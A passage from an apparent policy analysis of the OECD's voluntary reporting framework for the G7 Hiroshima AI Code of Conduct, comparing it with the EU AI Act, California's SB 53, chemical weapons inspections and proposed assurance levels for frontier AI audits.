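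*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies that AI companies publish, illustrates the problem. It gives Microsoft 75 percent for its "speak-up culture," citing Microsoft's statement that employees can raise concerns anonymously and with protection from retaliation. A grader cannot tell from the document whether employees trust that channel.

But companies that oppose scoring also have an interest in the outcome. Without scores, a company with weak practices gets the same listing as one with excellent practices. A ranking would take that benefit away from the weaker company and give the stronger one a reason to report more. Bogen and colleagues expect companies that seek a good reputation to lose interest if outsiders cannot see that their practices are better, and warn that companies may oppose closer comparison because it could expose gaps.

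A ranking could reduce participation, since the OECD cannot compel anyone to file. But the companies most likely to leave are those that expect to rank badly, and in Grossman and Milgrom's theory readers could infer this from their departure. Their departure would be evidence about safety only if the ranking measured safety, and a ranking of the existing reports would mostly measure the quality of the writing. The objectors are therefore right about such a ranking, but they have a weaker case against publishing comparable facts, such as whether an outside firm tested each model before release.

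The OECD may not be able to prevent rankings, because version 2.0 has checkboxes and anyone can count the ticks and publish a league table. Such a table would favour companies that tick boxes generously, which is a further reason for the OECD to offer something better.

### Does the law make a voluntary report redundant?

Several governments now require AI companies to provide some of the information that the OECD requests. The table shows the main laws as they stood in early December 2026.

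| Law | Who has to provide information | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU, with extra duties for the riskiest models | Mainly the EU's AI Office and companies that build on the models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and credit | Mainly authorities and customers | Most duties postponed to December 2027 |
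| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | The public; the state receives reports of serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | The public; the state receives reports of serious incidents | Signed in December 2025; due to apply from January 2027 |

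The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that pose systemic risks received additional questions. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which the Hiroshima framework lacks. The office can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

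Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is optional and that companies may use other suitable methods. Unlike the G7's Code of Conduct, the EU Code is a voluntary way to meet legal requirements. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

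Companies that use AI have had more of a reprieve. A new regulation moved the deadline for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The EU AI Act's transparency rules, including those for chatbots and AI-generated content, took effect in August 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*).

Companies may be able to reuse some of this work to comply with EU rules. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80 percent of the OECD's questions touch on matters that the EU rules cover, and that 58 percent of those questions align strongly or partly with the EU requirements.

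Multiplying the two figures gives about 46 percent of all the questions, or roughly 14 of the 31. A company's EU documents would be of little or no direct help with the rest. The 46 percent combines strong and partial alignment, and it doesn't measure how much work a company would save, since a company might reuse its evidence for ten easy answers and still spend weeks on one difficult one.

The voluntary report therefore takes less work because of the law, but mainly for companies that develop general-purpose models, which have already had to prepare documents for the AI Office. Many of the new French participants build applications or use other companies' models, and those with high-risk systems have until the end of 2027 to assemble most of their evidence. These are the firms the OECD most wanted to attract with version 2.0.

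Hiroshima reports remain useful to the public, including hospitals and researchers, because anyone can read them, while much of the information that companies give the AI Office under the EU's rules is confidential. Those rules require companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, but not most of their other documentation.

California's law, SB 53, overlaps more with what the OECD publishes. A large developer must publish its framework for managing catastrophic risks on its website and issue a report with each new advanced model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. For the largest American developers, a reader may now learn more from these documents than from the Hiroshima report, and has better reason to believe them. The OECD's questionnaire still covers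 subjects outside SB 53, such as privacy, content labels and research on social benefits, as well as companies far below the law's revenue threshold.

Japan has so far relied on softer rules. Its AI Act of 2025 only lets the government investigate companies and give them guidance and advice, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). A government working group's outline of 18 November would require suppliers of highly capable AI, including foreign companies, to take safety measures and report to the state. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026). If parliament adopts something like this, NEC will have been right to treat the Hiroshima framework as preparation for Japanese law.

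The leading developers have continued to report under the voluntary scheme even after becoming subject to binding rules. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed again in 2026, when they already had duties under European law and most of them also under Californian law. Meta and Mistral have to document their models for the AI Office, which should have reduced the work of preparing a Hiroshima report, yet neither had filed one by the end of November. This suggests that the work of preparing the answers was not what kept them away.

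Companies would have a much stronger reason to file if a government accepted the Hiroshima report in place of some of its own paperwork. The companies that told Ema and colleagues they wanted compatible rules were hoping for something like this. The OECD currently rules it out, stating beside the published reports that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. For a company that has to satisfy regulators in the EU and California, the Hiroshima report is therefore extra work.

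## Whether company self-reporting undermines categories built on monitoring states

The Hiroshima framework fits awkwardly into most typologies of AI institutions. One possible reason is that the people who wrote them had bodies that watch states in mind, such as nuclear inspectorates, and overlooked schemes in which companies report on themselves. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In the typologies, monitoring means that an international body checks whether states keep obligations they have accepted.
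2. Under the Hiroshima framework, companies report, and the governments that wrote the Code report nothing.
3. The framework is still a form of monitoring.
4. The typologies therefore miss a real kind of institution.

If this is right, governments that use the typologies to design new AI institutions are choosing from an incomplete list.

### The definitions are wider than the examples

The best-known examples of monitoring in the AI typologies, such as the IAEA and ICAO, do concern states.

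The definitions do not limit monitoring to states. Ho and colleagues define monitoring by its function and do not specify who has to follow the standards, while Maas and Villalobos and Trager and colleagues explicitly allow for companies to be monitored. The Forest Stewardship Council, one of Trager and colleagues' examples, is a private organisation.

The framework is an unusual case of monitoring, but the definitions do not exclude it, so it does not show that the categories are faulty. The argument that these categories have a gap is even weaker outside the AI debate, because Abbott and Snidal designed their governance triangle for schemes addressed to companies.

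The choice of examples still matters because people who design institutions tend to copy them. An official who looks up "monitoring" in these typologies will find a lot about nuclear safeguards and very little about the UN Global Compact, which is much more like the Hiroshima framework. This is a reason to add examples to the typologies, but not to redraw their categories.

### How treaty inspectors enter a private plant

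International inspectors have also examined private companies for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in inks and to make mustard gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, therefore has to inspect commercial plants.

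Only states, not companies, take on obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article VI requires each state to declare relevant chemical activities every year and to give inspectors access to the facilities on its territory. Article VII requires each state to prohibit people and companies, including through criminal law, from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. It also requires each state to set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty.

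In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 turns these obligations into duties for companies. About 350 organisations a year give the government information under the Act, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The government then sends its declarations to The Hague.

The UK National Authority's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), describes how inspections work. If a company uses more than ten tonnes a year of a chemical such as thiodiglycol, the OPCW may select its plant for inspection. The OPCW gives the National Authority at least 48 hours' notice, and the Authority telephones the company. Two to four inspectors usually come. British officials meet them at the airport, check their passports and equipment, and stay with them throughout the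 visit.

At the plant, the company gives a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then visit production areas, laboratories and warehouses, including disused buildings if they wish, and go through sales invoices, import papers and production records. They use these records to work out a mass balance, which compares the amount of a chemical the plant received or made with the amount it shipped, used or lost. If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes, made 40, sold 30, used 8 and lost 1 as waste, it should have 6 tonnes left. If only 4 are in the tanks, the company has to explain the missing 2. Occasionally the inspectors also have samples tested.

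The company can protect its trade secrets by covering unrelated equipment, or by letting inspectors pick a few documents at random and blacking out irrelevant parts. The inspection can last up to 96 hours. The inspectors then have a day to draft their findings, which the company and the National Authority can comment on.

Small errors in a declaration are common, and the company corrects them. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which inspectors can report if missing records or locked doors prevent them from ruling out a diversion. The United Kingdom must answer to the other parties for this finding, because it suggests that the country is breaking the treaty. The company answers to the British government, which can prosecute it under British law for keeping inadequate records or refusing access.

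Inspectors visit only a few plants each year. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared that they produced certain organic chemicals on a large scale, and the OPCW inspected three such sites. Its two other British inspections that year were at a defence laboratory, and all five ended without unresolved issues. A company that doesn't know when it will be inspected still has a reason to fill in every declaration carefully.

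Nuclear inspectors likewise visit privately run plants under agreements with states. International monitoring has therefore long included company self-reporting, and the Hiroshima framework differs because companies report directly to the international body instead of through a state. Even RATP, a state-owned French transport operator, reported on its own use of AI and not on behalf of France. But direct reporting isn't new either, since companies have reported to the UN Global Compact this way for more than 20 years.

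### Monitoring or publication?

It is harder to say whether the framework counts as monitoring at all. The OECD gathers information but mostly leaves readers to compare it with the Code, and it does not routinely judge any company. The OECD calls the framework a monitoring mechanism, but one meant "to facilitate the application" of the Code, which sounds more like helping companies than checking them.

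If monitoring requires a judgement, the OECD is acting as a publisher. A public registry that puts companies' accounts online without auditing them is useful, but few people would call it a financial inspectorate. The framework would then not be a monitoring body, so it would not be a counterexample to that category. One could still object that the typologies have no category for publishers, but Maas and Villalobos left such bodies out deliberately.

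If monitoring only requires gathering information, the framework counts as monitoring, but it still fits Ho and colleagues' spectrum, which already places self-reporting at the mild end.

The argument for a gap therefore depends on using "monitoring" in two senses, a loose one for the Hiroshima framework and a strict one for the typologies. If either sense is used throughout, the conclusion doesn't follow.

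A defender could reply that the judging happens outside the OECD. Regulators sometimes require disclosures because they expect campaigners to use them against companies that misbehave. Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic (2019) argue in *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* that such informal roles may matter more than official ones in schemes that no state enforces. They were writing about schemes run jointly by companies, campaigners and sometimes states, but the point could apply here. On this view, the OECD, journalists and researchers together form a monitoring system, although none of them does all the monitoring.

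This is the best defence of the argument, but it depends on what readers do, and nobody is required to read or judge the reports. So far, researchers have mostly described patterns across groups of reports, and a proposal to rank individual reports met with objections.

The defender could also point out that the OECD may delist a company for conduct that is inconsistent with its report, which would require the OECD to judge that conduct. But the OECD would be judging the conduct against the company's report, not against the Code.

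### Is the OECD the orchestrator?

Political scientists also classify such schemes by how one body governs through another. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) compares delegation and orchestration as ways of doing this.

In delegation, a principal gives an agent authority under certain conditions, pays it, watches its performance, and can take the authority back, as when a government hires a private military contractor. In orchestration, the governing body cannot force others to act. It looks for a third party that already shares its aims and offers support, such as money, guidance or public approval. It can steer the third party a little by attaching conditions to this support.

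Some member states of the World Health Organization wanted to remain the only source of reports about disease outbreaks on their territory. The organisation nevertheless supported new networks that spread information about outbreaks over the internet, and the member states accepted these networks after they proved useful during the SARS epidemic. An international body was already bypassing governments to obtain information, although the information concerned events in their countries and not the conduct of companies.

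When a principal delegates, it chooses an agent for its skill, so the main danger is that the agent is unwilling to do work it is able to do. Orchestration tends to fail for a different reason, because the orchestrator has to choose a partner for its goals, and a willing partner may lack the skill to do the work.

Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *International organizations as orchestrators*, study cases in which an international organisation steers others, often through NGOs, because its own authority and resources are limited. To be an orchestrator in this sense, the OECD would need helpers who influence AI companies on its behalf. It has a few. The University of Tokyo wrote a handbook for companies that want to report, and the French organisation CeSIA compared the questionnaire with EU law for the OECD's blog. But these helpers assist companies in filing reports, and no similar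 helper checks what the companies write.

The G7 fits the role of orchestrator better. It wrote the Code and wanted monitoring but had no staff to do it, so it turned to an organisation with similar aims. All G7 countries belong to the OECD, but it has 38 members, so they cannot simply command it. In a summary of the pilot published by the UK government (2024), the G7 promised to refine the framework "with the support of the OECD", which suggests a partner rather than a contractor.

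The relationship also has a slight element of delegation. The OECD administers a scheme that bears the name of a G7 process, and the G7 could presumably ask someone else to run it. A threat to do so would not be very credible, because few other organisations have the staff, the contacts with companies and the experience with AI policy. Abbott and colleagues treat the difference between delegation and orchestration as a matter of degree, with delegation becoming more like orchestration when an agent is hard to replace.

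Their explanation of why governments orchestrate also fits the G7. A formal transfer of authority attracts opponents and often needs approval in advance. A treaty that let the OECD inspect AI developers would need approval from national legislatures, including the US Senate, while the voluntary questionnaire did not need it. However, they expect governments that want public credit to prefer an agent they control closely, and the G7 has been keen to claim credit for the Hiroshima process.

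The simplest explanation for why nobody judges the reports is that the G7 did not ask for judgements. Neither of the typical failures explains it. The OECD has not refused to judge companies, and its bribery reviews show that it has experience of close examination, though not of AI developers.

### Regulator, intermediary and target

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, offer a broader model with three roles. A regulator makes the rules, a target is supposed to follow them, and an intermediary works with the regulator to influence the target. The regulator may command or encourage the intermediary, so the model covers both delegation and orchestration. Here the G7 is the regulator, the OECD is the intermediary, and the companies are the targets.

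Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, such as staff, expertise, independence or legitimacy. The OECD gives the G7 staff and expertise, and probably some legitimacy among countries outside the group. It is formally independent of the reporting companies, but it needs them to take part.

Abbott and colleagues suggest that regulators will rely more on intermediaries to interpret rules that are broad or ambiguous. The Code is both broad and ambiguous, and the OECD turned the Code's 11 actions into a questionnaire. An intermediary that interprets rules extensively can become a second regulator, and the OECD came close to becoming one when it added questions about AI agents, which the Code does not mention.

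Targets can also send information back through the intermediary. Companies told the OECD that the first questionnaire was unclear, and the OECD rewrote it. If companies find parts of the Code impossible to apply, the OECD could in principle tell the G7, which could then revise the Code.

The same channel gives companies a way to weaken the rules. Abbott and colleagues define capture as one party dominating another so much that the second can no longer do its job independently. Leading AI developers advised the OECD on the questionnaire, and any of them can stop reporting if they dislike the questions. That gives them influence but does not prove capture, and some questions in version 2.0 are more demanding than the old ones.

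The three-role model describes the framework well, but it is too broad to settle whether the framework is a new kind of institution, because it would fit almost as well if the OECD inspected every developer or only maintained the website. The OECD is mainly the G7's intermediary. It is an orchestrator only to a small extent, when it encourages others to help companies report.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

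Many schemes monitor both states and companies to some extent, and much of the confusion comes from treating the two as opposites. It is clearer to ask separately who wrote the norm, whom it addresses, who supplies the evidence and who judges it.

| Scheme | Who wrote the norm? | Whom does it address? | Who supplies the evidence? | Who judges it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | G7 governments | Companies and other organisations, directly | The reporting organisation | Nobody routinely; readers may |
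| Anti-bribery reviews | States that negotiated the Convention | States, which must make foreign bribery a crime | The government, OECD staff, and outsiders including companies | The other parties to the Convention |
| Country-by-country tax reporting | OECD and G20 governments | States, which must require large groups to report | Groups report on their business; governments report on their own systems | Tax authorities judge groups; other governments judge national systems |
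| Chemical inspections | States that negotiated the Convention | States, which must bind companies by law | Companies, through their government, and the inspectors' own checks | Inspectors report; the member states review compliance; national courts try offenders |

Companies supply some of the evidence in all four schemes, so self-reporting does not set the Hiroshima framework apart. It is the only one that addresses companies directly, rather than through national law, and the only one that makes nobody responsible for judging. The UN Global Compact would look almost the same in this comparison, except that the UN chose its principles.

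The table also shows that a scheme can have two levels. In tax reporting and chemical inspections, companies answer to a national authority and states answer to each other. A typology that sorts schemes by whether they monitor states or companies has to put each of these in one category, and so leaves out one of its levels. That is a fair criticism of such a typology, but the Hiroshima framework has only one level, so it is not evidence for the criticism.

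The four questions leave out how much the judge can see and what happens after a bad result. For example, a tax official at a desk and an inspector in a chemical plant both count as judges. Still, readers can change one answer at a time and see which category the framework would then fall into.

### If independent auditors checked the reports

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Auditors would see confidential information, check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot create justified trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them.

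The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on an audit. Its cost figures are its own rough and very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Usually one AI system, with limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
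| AAL-2 | At least several months | One or more systems, internal records and interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All relevant systems, hardware and governance, with surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

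Suppose a company reports that outside experts test every model before release. At AAL-1, auditors could test one model themselves and read the company's description of its procedure, but they would largely have to trust the company about the rest. At AAL-2, they could check records and interview staff to find out whether the company followed the procedure for the releases they sampled. To confirm that every model was tested, they would need something like AAL-3, because a model outside the sample might not have been tested. AAL-4 is for cases where auditors must assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them.

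In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Only a few of the organisations reporting to the OECD belong to either group, and a consultancy with fewer than ten employees could not pay for even the cheapest audit. The OECD could limit audits to the largest developers, or audit a few reports chosen at random each year, as the OPCW does with chemical plants.

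With such audits, the framework would meet even the strict definition of monitoring that Ho and colleagues use, though it would still monitor companies rather than states. It would most closely resemble the Forest Stewardship Council, which uses outside certifiers.

If auditors only confirm that a report is true, readers will know what the company does but not whether it follows the G7's Code of Conduct. To judge that, auditors would have to decide what the G7 meant by "independent" tests and "appropriate" measures, and so would write much of the standard themselves.

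Audits also bring back the problem of independence, because companies that pay their auditors can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the public board that Congress created after the Enron scandal.

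At AAL-4, auditors would provide what Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" confirmation, strong enough, for example, to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety. The auditors would still inspect companies, but if two governments relied on the audits to check each other's promises, the auditors would also be monitoring states, much as chemical weapons inspectors do.

### If national law required companies to report

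If the G7 countries passed laws requiring their large AI developers to file Hiroshima reports, and changed nothing else, Meta and xAI would have to file, and customers would no longer have to guess what a missing report means. A false statement might lead to a fine, depending on the law.

The framework would then become a compulsory disclosure scheme. Governments would have agreed on a common reporting duty, so it would come close to what Maas and Villalobos call policy coordination. It would not yet count as monitoring in the strict sense, because the Code's 11 actions would still be voluntary, and a company could obey the law by honestly reporting that it ignores half of them.

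If, as in the tax system, regulators used the Hiroshima reports to decide whom to investigate and the OECD organised reviews of the regulators, the framework would enter the category that Trager and colleagues prefer, in which an international body monitors jurisdictions. Compulsory filing alone would move the framework only part of the way.

### If governments vouched for the reports

A company could also send its report to its own government, which would forward it to the OECD and vouch for its accuracy. This would shift some responsibility for the report to the government, but how much would depend on what vouching means.

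If a minister added a letter welcoming the company's efforts, that would be an endorsement and would not change the framework's category. But if a government accepted responsibility for the report, so that a false one counted against the country as well as the company, the state would also become an addressee, with its own obligation to keep its companies' reports accurate. The framework would then belong with schemes in which states report on themselves, such as the Paris Agreement.

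If other governments could question the report and publish their conclusions, the process would become a form of peer review. If they could also send inspectors, it would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country on 12 hours' notice. According to the UK National Authority, no country has ever demanded one, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse one another even when a treaty gives them the means.

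Governments would need to know what they were vouching for. The British government can vouch for its chemical declarations because the law requires companies to keep records and allow inspections. Most governments have no comparable access to AI developers, and some would hesitate to embarrass a company they regard as a national champion. A government that vouched for its leading developer's report would share the blame if the report proved false. It therefore has good reason to check the report first, and perhaps even better reason not to vouch for it at all.
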